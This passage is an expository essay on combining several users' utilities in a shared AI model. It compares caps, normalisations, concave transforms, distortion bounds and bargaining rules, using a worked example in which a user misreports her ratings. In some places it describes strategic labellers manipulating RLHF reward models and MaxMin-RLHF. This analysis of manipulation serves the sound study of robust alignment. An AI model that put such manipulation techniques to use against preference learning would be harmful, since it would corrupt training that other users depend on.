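Here u is a user's utility for an option, and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation are taken over that user's utilities for all the options. In the second row, φ lists an option's features and θ lists the weights the user puts on them.

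### Hard caps

In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) describes an AI agent that builds a model of each person, asks the modelled people to rate possible futures, and adds up the ratings. He keeps every rating between 0 and 1, which he calls "a sort of normalization".

Suppose the assistant accepts utilities from 0 to 10. At k = 3, Ana reports utilities of (30, 0, 18), which the cap reduces to (10, 0, 10). The sums are then 17 for A, 10 for B and 26 for C, so C wins and the capture fails. Ana's exaggeration also hurts her own case, because the assistant now treats her as liking C as much as A.

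She can do better by subtracting 20 from each of the inflated numbers. The result, (10, −20, −2), still represents her preferences accurately, but the cap turns it into (10, 0, 0), and plan A wins by 17 to 16. The effect of a hard cap therefore depends on a user's arbitrary zero and unit.

An assistant that rescales Ana's utilities, multiplying them all by the same positive number, still represents her preferences correctly and still maximises a weighted sum. Truncating her utilities replaces her preferences with ones she doesn't have. The assistant can then reject a gamble that all its users prefer, which can also happen with concave transforms.

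The cap does limit the damage. Within a range of 0 to 10, Ana can't claim to prefer A to C by more than 10 points. The others lose 9 points in total if A replaces C, so she can still get A chosen. If one more person like Chloe joined, they would lose 12, and Ana's report alone could no longer get A chosen. Since Ana really gains 4 from the switch, her lie can reduce the group's total utility by at most 10 − 4 = 6 points, however many users there are, as long as the others' records are accurate.

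### Bounds on reward parameters

Many learning methods don't store a utility for each option. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) represents each user by a vector of weights on the features of an outcome. The best policy for the group depends on the weighted average of these vectors, so a user with a longer vector pulls the average further in their direction.

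A designer can limit inflated intensity claims by shrinking any user's weight vector longer than B to length B. This scales all the weights by the same factor, so it preserves the user's preferences. Clipping each weight separately can reverse them. Suppose a user puts weights of 6 and 2 on two features, and plan X scores (1, 0) on those features while plan Y scores (0, 2). The user prefers X by 6 to 4. If the assistant clips each weight at 3, the weights become 3 and 2, and it concludes that the user prefers Y by 4 to 3.

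Even with rescaling, limiting the weights doesn't limit utilities, because some options may have far more of a feature than others. The strategic labeller in Kleine Buening and colleagues' construction exploited this by moving all the permitted weight to an irrelevant feature on which one answer scored 9.95. Range normalisation would have stopped that attack because, with only two answers, each of the ten honest labellers would have given 1 point to answer a and the liar 1 point to answer b.

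Wojtowicz and colleagues also analyse rules that ignore the length of the vectors. For each choice the system will face, the assistant works out which option each user's weights favour and counts that as a vote. Like a majority vote between two plans, this rule is strategyproof because it ignores how much each user cares.

### The same range for everyone

Range normalisation keeps some of that information. It applies the zero-one rule that Hausman discussed to whatever options the assistant considers, with a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 in the running example. Dividing (30, 0, 18) by its range and multiplying by 10 gives (10, 0, 6) again, so the assistant picks plan C whatever k is. This works equally well against deliberate inflation and against errors from assuming the wrong rationality parameter, because both multiply all of a user's utilities by one number.

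Economists call the resulting rule relative utilitarianism, after Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). They start from Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining people's preferences can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of A and C to depend only on how each person ranks A and C. But we can measure how strongly Ana prefers A to C only by comparing them with another option. Her 6 for plan C came from a gamble between A and B. Dhillon and Mertens therefore weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by allowing intensities to matter, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker set.

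Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation, which fills in the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. They ask how much probability a planner would move from Ana's best option to her worst in exchange for moving one percentage point from Ben's worst option to his best. They then assume three things about this exchange rate:

1. It depends only on Ana's and Ben's preferences, not on anyone else's. This rules out giving extra weight to people with unusual tastes.
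2. It stays the same if people change their minds about a redundant option, meaning one that each of them considers exactly as good as some gamble over the others.
3. It doesn't depend on who is who.

These assumptions, together with the condition that the planner respects unanimous preferences, imply an exchange rate of one to one, which is range normalisation with equal weights. Börgers and Choo use the assumptions to describe how a planner might choose and take no position on whether a planner should choose that way. Their planner also knows nothing about people except their preferences. A designer who has other evidence that Ana is in pain has a reason to reject the one-to-one rate, and the proof does not show otherwise.

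### Lying about shape

Ana can no longer gain by multiplying all her utilities, but she can still gain by misreporting their relative sizes. If she reports (10, 0, 0), denying that the compromise is worth anything to her, Plan A wins by 17 to 16.

Ben can respond by rating plan C at 8 instead of 6, which puts it ahead by 18 to 17. Chloe could get the same result by rating A below 6. But if Ben copies Ana's trick while the other two are honest, and reports that only plan B is worth anything, plans A, B and C total 17, 10 and 16, and he gets plan A, his worst. Misreporting how the plans compare can therefore hurt the person who does it, which using a larger multiplier never could, so users now need some idea of how the others will report.

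Users need much less information about each other's reports to gain by lying when the assistant responds gradually to what they report. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer who fine-tunes one language model for several groups. Each group reports a reward for every possible response, scaled so that the largest reward is 1 or the rewards add up to 1. The developer maximises the total reward minus a penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. If a group's rewards differ between responses and are all above zero, the group always gains by understating its reward for its least favourite response, whatever the others report. If its lowest reward is already zero, the group can still gain by lying under conditions that Sun and colleagues consider very likely to hold. In experiments with real language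 models, they also found lies that benefited the group telling them.

With a common form of the penalty, the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(total reward/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the assistant uses this rule to pick among the three plans, with equal starting probabilities and λ = 5. If everyone is honest, it picks C 69% of the time and A 25%, and Ana's expected utility is 6.64. If she rates C at 5 instead of 6, A's chance rises to 29% and her expected utility to 6.73. This small lie would achieve nothing if the assistant simply picked the plan with the largest sum, because Ana would have to rate C below 1 to change the choice.

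Changing the scaling formula can't solve this. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences either is vulnerable to lying or makes one person a dictator.

### A fixed total

If each user's utilities must add up to 1, as Fickinger and colleagues assume, honest reports give 1.04 for plan A, 0.63 for B and 1.34 for C, so the assistant picks C. But Ana's lie is more effective here than under range normalisation, where she won by a single point in 17. When she claims that only A matters, her full total of 1 goes to A, which beats C by 1.41 to 0.96.

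A fixed total also weights hopes and fears differently, even when everyone is honest. Suppose there are ten plans. One user badly wants one plan and doesn't care about the rest, so that plan gets the full point. Another user badly wants to avoid one plan and likes the other nine equally, so each of those gets 1/9. Granting the first user's wish therefore counts nine times as much as avoiding the plan the second user fears. Range normalisation would give both users a gap of 1 between their best and worst plans.

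### Equal variance

The third common scale gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely each person's utilities spread around their average. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, defend it as the best way to give everyone "equal say". They mostly discuss how a person should weigh rival moral theories, but they intend the method for comparisons between people too.

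They object that range normalisation depends only on a person's best and worst options. Suppose there are 100 plans. One user considers 50 of them fine and the other 50 terrible. Another has one dream plan and one nightmare, and rates the other 98 between 0.45 and 0.55. In most choices between two plans, the first user's utilities will differ by a full point or not at all, while the second user's will differ by less than a tenth of a point. Equalising variance instead raises the second user's utilities by a factor of about 6.6 relative to the first's.

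MacAskill and colleagues also give two formal arguments for equal variance. The first is that someone who rates every option the same has no influence on the decision, so one can measure influence by how far a person's ratings are from being all the same. If this distance is measured geometrically, with each option as one dimension, giving everyone the same influence means giving everyone the same variance. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this isn't obviously the right way to measure distance. Using the largest single difference instead would lead back to range normalisation. In the second argument, they consider how much a person can expect to gain from being given slightly more weight, before anyone knows how the rest of the weight will be divided. The expected gain is the same for everybody only under equal variance.

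If all three users report honestly, plan A scores 0.16, B scores −1.51 and C scores 1.36. Ana's lie of (10, 0, 0) now narrowly fails, with A scoring 0.43 and C scoring 0.49. But if she reports (10, 5, 0), A beats C by 0.25 to −0.03. Rating B in the middle of her scale reduces the variance of her report, so the assistant widens the gap between A and C.

A user who rates one option high, another low and everything else halfway between them can claim a gap of √(2m) standard deviations between the highest and lowest, where m is the number of options. The gap is 2.4 with three options and 14 with 100. Equal variance gives people equal influence on average but lets any of them concentrate it on a single decision, which helps someone pretending to have one overriding concern as much as someone who really has one.

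### Which options set the scale

All three scales depend on which options the assistant considers. Suppose it adds a plan D, which Ana rates at −30. Her range grows from 10 to 40, so on the common scale her utilities for A, B and C become 10, 7.5 and 9. The gap between A and C shrinks from 4 points to 1, though she likes both as much as before.

Users can exploit this if they are allowed to suggest plans. Suppose Ana proposes a plan D that she rates at 0 and that Ben and Chloe both rate at −30. Nobody would choose it. But the difference between A and C now looks small to Ben and Chloe, and their combined loss from A falls from 9 points to 2.25:

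| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 7.5 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Chloe | 9.25 | 7.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum | 26.75 | 17.5 | 25 | 0 |

Plan A wins, and every number in the table is honest.

At the other extreme, when there are only two plans, each user gives one of them 10 and the other 0, so range normalisation becomes a majority vote. Majority votes can produce cycles. If one user ranks the plans A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. MacAskill and colleagues prove that any method of this kind can produce such cycles if it sets a new scale for each decision.

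MacAskill and colleagues prefer to set the scale once, using the average range or variance over all the decisions that might arise. Ana's influence can then vary between decisions, small when the choice is where to have lunch and large when it affects her health. This requires knowing how likely each decision is and how every user would feel about it. MacAskill and colleagues accept this requirement because they are describing what makes a decision right, not how to reach one, but a working assistant needs a procedure it can carry out. The assistant would also have to watch for users who claim to be indifferent about decisions that rarely arise.

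*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* gives a case in which the wider set of options is clearly needed. Four children would each have 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y. A fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure. If the scale covers only these two options, x wins by four to one. If it also covers possibilities in which one of the first four children dies, an extra toy is worth almost nothing on it, and y wins. The paper shows that relative utilitarianism has an axiomatic basis whether the scale is set by the available options or by everything possible. It also warns that, under a related approach that leaves the set of relevant outcomes open, a planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking that set.

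### When someone has more at stake

Even with a well-chosen set of options, a common scale makes the person with the most at stake count no more than anyone else. Suppose plan A would relieve Ana of severe pain, and her true utilities are (100, 0, 60). The true totals are 107 for A and 76 for C, but after range normalisation the assistant picks C, and the group loses 31 points. If her utilities were a hundred times those in the original table, the group would lose 391 points.

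The same rule enlarges weak preferences. It gives no weight to a user who is exactly indifferent between two plans, but if a user would be a thousandth of a point happier with one of them, it stretches that difference to the full scale, so a user with a whim has as much say as a user in pain.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the scale is for, and MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. First, everyone's best and worst may really be equally far apart, as Hausman argued for preference satisfaction. In that case Ana could never have gained more than the others, and the group loses nothing. Second, the distances may differ, but a designer might still equalise them out of fairness, to stop a utility monster from dominating every decision, and accept the loss of 31 points. Third, there may be no fact about how Ana's gains compare with Ben's, in which case the scale is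 just a reasonable basis for agreement. Only a designer who takes the second view is deliberately giving up welfare, but anyone who doubts the first has to consider how much welfare the scale could lose.

### Distortion

Distortion measures this kind of loss as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total utility to the total a rule achieves. Suppose 100 people must choose between x and y. Fifty-one of them would gain 0.01 each from x, and the other 49 would gain 1 each from y. A majority vote picks x, and so does range normalisation on these two options. The total utility is then 0.51, while y would have given 49, so the ratio is 96. If the 51 had gained only 0.001 each, the ratio would have been 961, and it grows without limit as their gain approaches zero.

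Researchers usually avoid infinite ratios by assuming that people's true utilities already share a scale. If each person's utilities add up to 1, the 51 people must get at least 0.5 each from x, since they prefer it. The total is then at least 25.5 for x and at most 74.5 for y, so the ratio is below 3. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption, which excludes people who barely care about either option.

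Even this assumption doesn't keep the ratio small when there are many options. The distortion of any rule that uses only rankings must grow at least in proportion to √m, where m is the number of options, even if the rule can choose at random. Fickinger and colleagues come close to this limit with a robot that people operate in turn, designed to give them a reason to reveal their true rankings. Its distortion is at most of the order of √(m log m).

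Noisy choices give some information about intensity, because people make more mistakes when their preference is weak. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Boltzmann model with the same β. In the example with 100 people and β = 5, the 51 with a mild preference for x choose almost at random, while the other 49 nearly always pick y, so y wins 74% of comparisons. If β were 1,000, even the people with a mild preference would choose consistently, and x would win 51%.

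Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 |
| 2.5 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 5.00 |

Unlike √m, this limit doesn't depend on the number of options. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. The method looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery would beat in pairwise comparisons, averaged over the population, instead of estimating a reward for each answer. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, with the β of 0.25 used earlier (equivalent to 2.5 if utilities run from 0 to 1), plan C wins 59% of comparisons with A and 67% with B, so the method always picks C.

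Standard RLHF does worse in the worst case, with a distortion of at least about β, roughly twice the optimum when β is large. Developers normally keep the trained model close to the original, and with that restriction RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can even be unlimited if developers don't choose the two answers in each comparison independently. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in all these cases.

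Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to groups of users. An average over the whole population can look good even when a small group does badly, so their method aims to do well for every group on a list, even when groups overlap. It learns a single policy that can give different answers to members of different groups, and each group's distortion approaches the same limit as in the table. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is allowed to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

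This method could help an assistant that answers each user separately, but Ana, Ben and Chloe have to share one plan. The guarantees also depend on the assumption that nobody's utilities exceed 1. They limit what the assistant can lose by not seeing differences in intensity within that range, but they do not cover a user who really cares ten times as much as the range allows.

### One person, several accounts

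Every method in this section limits each user's influence, but in practice the limit usually applies to each account. If Ana opens three accounts and reports her true utilities on each, together they contribute (30, 0, 18), and plan A wins by 37 to 34. She has regained a scale factor of 3 without exaggerating in any report.

Extra accounts also undo the protection that a cap gives to large groups. Suppose Ana faces Ben and a hundred people like Chloe, who together would lose 306 points from plan A. If she reports honestly, she needs 77 accounts to outweigh them, because each adds 4 points to A's side. If each account reports (10, 0, 0), she needs only 31.

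Sun and colleagues model a similar problem. Each group reports its size to the developer, who multiplies the group's rewards by that number, so a group can gain influence by overstating its size. A publicly known maximum size limits this lie as a cap limits a utility, but a small group can still claim the maximum.

A shared assistant could check identities, but this would reduce users' privacy somewhat and would work only if false identities are hard to get. It could instead count accounts with very similar reports as one person. Ana could evade that rule by varying her reports slightly, while three people who honestly wanted the same thing would lose two thirds of their combined influence.

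## Concave transforms of utility

A cap stops counting a user's utility above some level. A concave transform keeps counting it, but at a falling rate. The assistant applies a function f to each user's utility and chooses the option with the largest value of

f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

where f always rises, but more and more slowly. A user who goes from 0 to 10 then adds more to the sum than one who goes from 100 to 110.

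### The power family

The standard family of such functions has one parameter, ρ:

f(u) = u^(1−ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ), or ln u when ρ = 1

The slope at utility u is u^(−ρ), so doubling someone's utility divides the value of a further small gain to them by 2^ρ.

| ρ | What the assistant maximises | Value of a small gain at level 10, compared with level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain sum | 1 |
| 0.5 | Sum of square roots | 0.32 |
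| 1 | Sum of logarithms | 0.1 |
| 2 | Minus the sum of reciprocals | 0.01 |
| → ∞ | Utility of the worst-off person | 0 |

Adding logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the utilities together. Economists call this product Nash welfare, after John Nash, whose solution to the bargaining problem is the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains. As ρ grows, the assistant gives more weight to the lowest utility, and in the limit it considers only the worst-off person, a rule called maximin.

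These functions don't work with negative utilities, and some don't work with 0 either. The assistant therefore has to decide where each user's zero lies, which a plain sum doesn't require.

### Priority to the worse off

The moral case for a concave transform is prioritarianism, which Chappell also used against Nozick's monster. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) defines a prioritarian as someone who gives extra weight to gains at a lower absolute level of utility. An egalitarian cares instead about the gap between people. If Ana were alone in the world, a prioritarian would still think her gains mattered less as her life got better, but an egalitarian would have no one to compare her with.

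Prioritarians give a unit of utility less weight when it goes to someone who already has a lot of utility. This is easy to confuse with diminishing returns. A second blanket adds less to a cold person's utility than the first, but a plain sum already takes that into account before any prioritarian discount is applied.

Diminishing returns and a concave transform of utility have different effects on a utility monster's share. In the earlier example with 100 units and 20 people, one of whom has a multiplier of 10, diminishing returns gave each person a utility of m√x, and the monster took 84%. If utility is instead m·x and the assistant adds up the square roots, each person contributes √(m·x) and the monster takes 34%. Its share is smaller because the square root now shrinks the multiplier as well as the resource. If utility is m√x and the assistant also adds up the square roots, the monster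 takes 20%.

### How much the monster gets

Suppose each person's utility is their multiplier times their resources, so that a plain sum would give the monster everything. A person with multiplier m and x units adds (m·x)^(1−ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ) to the total, and a little more of the resource raises this at the rate m^(1−ρ)·x^(−ρ). At the best division these rates are equal for everybody, so each person's share is proportional to

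m^((1−ρ)/ρ)

For the monster with m = 10, this gives:

| ρ | Monster's share | Monster's utility | Each other person's utility | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 345 | 3.4 | 410 |
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 5 | 145 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 16 | 5.2 | 115 |
| → ∞ | 0.5% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 105 |

When ρ is below 1, the exponent is positive, so a larger multiplier still means a larger share. A mild transform therefore raises the multiplier a monster needs to take most of the resources, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. At ρ = 0.5, a monster with m = 1,000 gets 98% of the resources. At ρ = 0.9, it would need a multiplier of about 320 billion to get half.

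At ρ = 1 the multiplier makes no difference, because ln(m·x) = ln m + ln x and the assistant can't change ln m by moving resources. When ρ is above 1, the monster gets less than everyone else, because it is better off than they are with the same amount.

But a high ρ creates the opposite kind of monster, who receives more because they benefit less from each unit. Someone who gets only a tenth as much utility from each unit as the others do would receive 14% of the resources at ρ = 2 and 34% under maximin. The original monster also received 34% at ρ = 0.5.

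### Ana's capture threshold

With f in place of plain utility, multiplying Ana's numbers by k multiplies her contribution by only k^(1−ρ). For ρ below 1, her capture threshold becomes

k* = (the others' loss ÷ Ana's gain)^(1/(1−ρ))

where both quantities are now differences in f(u). With square roots, she gains √10 − √6 = 0.71 by moving from plan C to plan A, and the others together lose 2.97. The ratio is 4.16, and its square is about 17. Other values of ρ give:

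| ρ | Ana's threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 4,200 |
| 1 | None |

With logarithms, multiplying her reports by k adds the same ln k to every plan's total, so no amount of inflation helps. But a pure logarithm lets anyone veto a plan by rating it 0, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Plan C wins because it is the only plan without a zero, and if Ana reported 0 for C, the assistant would have no way to choose.

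Using ln(1 + u) avoids vetoes, and Ana still can't win by inflating. However large k is, her gain from the switch stays below ln(10/6) = 0.51, while the others lose 2.26. But the added 1 makes the result depend on the unit of measurement. If the assistant divided everyone's utilities by 100, ln(1 + u) would be almost the same as u, and a k of 2.6 would be enough for Ana to win.

Neither function stops Ana from lying about the shape of her ratings. If she reports (10, 0, 0) at k = 1, plan A beats plan C by 4.48 to 4.34 with ln(1 + u) and by 5.81 to 5.61 with square roots. She does have to lie more than under a plain sum, where plan A wins if she rates C anywhere below 1. With square roots, she must rate it below 0.04, but that offers little protection if she can enter any number she likes.

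A user can get around a concave transform by opening extra accounts, just as with a cap. With square roots, five accounts that honestly report Ana's utilities are enough to get plan A. With ln(1 + u), six accounts are enough, although she could not get plan A by inflating her utilities from a single account.

The higher threshold is a drawback when Ana's numbers are accurate. If she really cares 12 times as much as in the original table, square roots still pick plan C, and the group loses the same 39 points as under shrinkage. A prioritarian may accept this loss, but only if the numbers correctly describe how well off Ana is as well as how much she gains.

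### It pays to look badly off

Adding 100 to all of a user's utilities doesn't change how a plain sum ranks the options, but under a concave transform it changes how much that user's gains count. With square roots, a gain of 4 adds 2 to the sum when it starts from 0 but only about 0.2 when it starts from 100.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are all doing well, so that every number in the original table is 100 higher. If they are honest, plan C beats plan A by 31.08 to 30.83. Now suppose Ana claims to be 100 points worse off under every plan than she really is. She reports (10, 0, 6) instead of (110, 100, 106), and plan A wins by 23.51 to 23.23. Her report is still accurate about which plans she prefers and how much she gains from A, and understating her utility by 88 points would have been enough to make A win.

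This lie is hard to detect from behaviour, because adding a constant to someone's utilities doesn't change what they choose. The other two have the same incentive to lie. If all three claim to be 100 points worse off, the assistant is back to the original table and picks C. But anyone who stays honest while the others lie loses influence.

Accurate utility levels are useful because they distinguish two kinds of utility monster. Suppose Ana's utilities are (100, 0, 60). With Ben and Chloe at their original levels, plan C wins by 13.36 to 12.65 when the assistant adds up square roots. Ana would be far better off than the others under either plan A or plan C, so the extra 40 points she gets from plan A don't count for much. Now suppose her gains are so large because she is in pain and the others are fine. If Ben's and Chloe's numbers are 90 points higher, plan A wins by 29.34 to 27.54. Each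 person stands to gain or lose the same amount in both cases. The transform gives less weight to the gains of Nozick's monster, which is already flourishing, and more to those of Chappell's, which is in agony. A cap can't make this distinction. But the transform also gives a user who wants to exploit the assistant a reason to pretend to be in agony.

The assistant could instead set everyone's worst option to 0, as range normalisation does, so that nobody could lie about their level. It would then give priority to people who are getting the worst of their own options rather than to people whose lives are going badly.

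### Distorted utilities in bargaining

Suppose Ana and Ben use Nash's bargaining rule to divide one unit of a good, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. Each reports a utility function, and the rule picks the division with the largest product of reported utilities. As with Nash welfare, multiplying a report by 10 doesn't change the division. But *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) shows that a person can get a larger share by misreporting the shape of their utility function.

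Suppose Ana's true utility from a share x is √x, which makes her averse to risk, and Ben's utility equals his share, 1 − x. If both are honest, the rule maximises √x·(1 − x) and Ana gets a third. If she claims that her utility also equals her share, the rule maximises x·(1 − x) and she gets half. Her claim is another way of looking badly off, because a third of the good really gives her 58% of the utility she would get from all of it, but she claims that it gives her only 33%.

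Crawford and Varian's result applies when the bargainers may report only concave functions, so nobody can claim to enjoy risk. A straight line is then the best report whatever the other person does, so both report one and split the good equally. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, points out that this favours the more risk-averse person, who has more room to lie. Ben was already reporting a straight line, so his share falls from two thirds to a half when the other person reports one too.

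Gómez then drops the restriction to concave reports. In the same example, any share for Ana between a quarter and a half can then be an equilibrium, and whoever commits to a report first has the advantage. If Ben commits first, he can claim that he gets half of his maximum utility only once he has three quarters of the good. Nash's rule guarantees each person at least half of their reported maximum, so Ben must get at least three quarters. Ana can either accept a quarter or make a report that clashes with his, which in Gómez's model leads to a coin toss for the whole good. She has no reason to refuse the quarter, since it is worth as much to her as the coin toss (√¼ = ½).

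With several goods, people can also lie about which ones they want. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved a more reassuring result for two people and a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's. Suppose both had equal budgets and bought what they truly wanted at market prices. The resulting division is always an equilibrium of the game in which they misreport their utilities, so lying doesn't have to end in waste, although the game can have other equilibria.

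*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends this to more than two people and suggests that a planner could steer them to such a division by accepting only linear reports. It also studies public goods, which everyone shares. These are closer to the assistant's problem, because Ana, Ben and Chloe all have to live with the same plan. For public goods the result needs stronger assumptions, and Kıbrıs gives a two-person example in which an equilibrium with linear reports leaves both people worse off than they could have been. His bargainers also have a private good to contribute toward the public one, whereas the three users have nothing to contribute unless the designer gives them something.

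### A gamble that everyone prefers

Even if everyone is honest, an assistant that adds up concave transforms of utility can choose an option that all its users like less than another. Suppose the assistant can either give Ana and Ben a utility of 4.1 each or flip a fair coin to decide which of them gets 9 and which gets 1. Both have an expected utility of 5 from the coin flip, so both prefer it. But the sum of the square roots is 3 + 1 = 4 whichever way the coin lands, against 2 × √4.1 ≈ 4.05 for the sure option, so the assistant chooses the sure option.

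The condition it violates, ex ante Pareto, requires the assistant to choose a gamble that everyone prefers beforehand. Harsanyi's theorem implies that an expected-utility maximiser that doesn't use a weighted sum must sometimes violate this condition. According to Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014), anyone who wants more equality than the theorem allows has to choose between irrationality and paternalism.

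*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes this objection and adds that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their own utility functions already reflect. If Ana's utility from 9 units of comfort were much less than 9 times her utility from one unit, her utility numbers would already reflect that. Applying the transform as well makes the assistant more cautious on her behalf than she is herself.

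The author argues that adding an exception for unanimous preferences would make the assistant inconsistent. Suppose a third option gives Ana 9 and Ben 1.04 for certain, so that the square roots sum to 4.02. The assistant prefers the sure 4.1 each to this option (4.05 to 4.02), and this option to the coin flip (4.02 to 4). But the exception makes it prefer the coin flip to the sure 4.1 each, because both people do, so its preferences are circular.

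How much utility Ana and Ben lose to this conflict also depends on whether the assistant transforms their utilities from each decision or their running totals. If it faced this choice 100 times and applied square roots to each decision separately, Ana and Ben would end up with 410 each. Flipping the coin every time would give each of them about 500, usually within 80 points. An assistant that applied the square root to their running totals would therefore flip the coin. Running totals would also make repeated capture harder, since every decision that Ana wins reduces the weight of her next gain.

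### Prospects or outcomes

Defenders of the sure option reply that people's preferences about the gamble rest on ignorance. In Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's example, two children will go blind unless a stranger treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8 each). The other would give one child perfect sight (1) and leave the other with a severe impairment (0.65), with each child equally likely to get the better outcome. The second medicine gives each child a higher expected utility, 0.825.

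Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew who would lose out, she would rightly prefer the first medicine. She doesn't know, but someone will lose out either way, so she can work out that she would prefer the first medicine with full information. They argue that it is irrational for people to choose against a preference they know they would have whatever the facts turned out to be. If Teresa did so, she also couldn't tell the loser that she had acted for his sake, because a guardian who knew the facts would have objected.

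The argument can't persuade a utilitarian, who would give one child 1 and the other 0.65 even with full information, because the total is larger. It also requires a strong priority for the worse off. The riskier medicine ranks higher under both the square root and the logarithm, and in the power family the safer one ranks higher only when ρ is above about 1.3.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve deliberately made Teresa's patients children, so that she would have no reason to defer to their autonomy, and made her a stranger to them rather than someone acting on their behalf. An assistant's users are mostly adults, and it acts for them. Both differences support letting Ana and Ben have their coin flip.

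People also disagree about what it means for a gamble to be better for everyone. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle isn't fully defined. The coin flip looks good for Ana and for Ben, but it looks bad for "whoever loses the flip", who must be one of them. The principle may therefore not support the coin flip on the reading that the paper presents as more promising.

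One way to respect preferences about gambles and still care about equality is to take the square root of each person's expected utility. The coin flip then scores √5 + √5 = 4.47 and wins. But Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, finds this irrational in another way. He imagines a change in the climate that will help either the high latitudes or the low ones and harm the rest. Either way, the world will end up worse off and more unequal than before, but the change is harmless under this rule if everyone has a fair chance of being among the winners.

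Fleurbaey also criticizes adding up concave transforms. Suppose the coin gives Ana and Ben either 9 each or 1 each. No inequality can arise, yet the sum of square roots is still higher without the flip, by 4.05 to 4. He thinks a concern for equality can't justify overruling people in such a case.

His alternative has two steps. For each possible outcome, the assistant finds the utility that would be just as good if everybody had it, which for square roots is the square of the average root. It then takes the expected value of these numbers:

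| Rule | Coin flip, opposite luck | Coin flip, shared luck | 4.1 each for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of utilities | 10 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Expected sum of square roots | 4 | 4 | 4.05 |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 4 | 5 | 4.1 |

Only Fleurbaey's rule accepts the gamble when everyone wins or loses together and rejects it when one person must lose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument has the same limits, since it gives no reason to reject the first kind of gamble.

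However, the rule's choice can depend on how well off people are even when the decision doesn't affect them. Suppose Ana and Ben again share their luck, the sure option is now 4.5 each, and Chloe's utility is the same whatever happens. If Chloe is at 0, the rule selects the coin flip, but if she is at 100, it selects the sure option. Fleurbaey acknowledges this as a practical drawback and notes that such a rule could make decisions about the future depend on how well off the dead were. An assistant's users could therefore gain by misreporting how well off they are, even in decisions that don't concern them.

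### Concave objectives in AI

Hibbard's 2012 paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* proposes an AI agent that applies a concave function to each modelled person's rating of a possible future before averaging the ratings. This gives the agent more reason to help people whose ratings are low. Hibbard doesn't specify the function.

The agent judges the future by people's present values, so that it can't raise its score by changing what they want. It counts only people who already exist, so that it can't raise its score by creating people who are easy to please. Looking back in 2019, Hibbard described the concave function as a response to the tyranny of the majority and to evil intentions. He justified it by Rawls's theory of justice and called it "a hack".

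More recent work applies similar objectives to language models. The best-known example, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group of people. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that a labeller can manipulate it. *Projection Optimization* (2025) describes a training method for a family of objectives, with a parameter p that works much like ρ. The designer picks a target, such as a minimum reward on every objective, and the method trains the model to get as close to it as possible. At p = −∞ this becomes maximin, and the paper proves that, with m objectives, the lowest reward (after a penalty for moving away from the original model) falls short of the best achievable by at most (√m + 1) times the error in the target. With four objectives and an error of 0.1, that is at most 0.3. Different groups can use different values of p, and the method then trains the model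 to come close to satisfying all of them.

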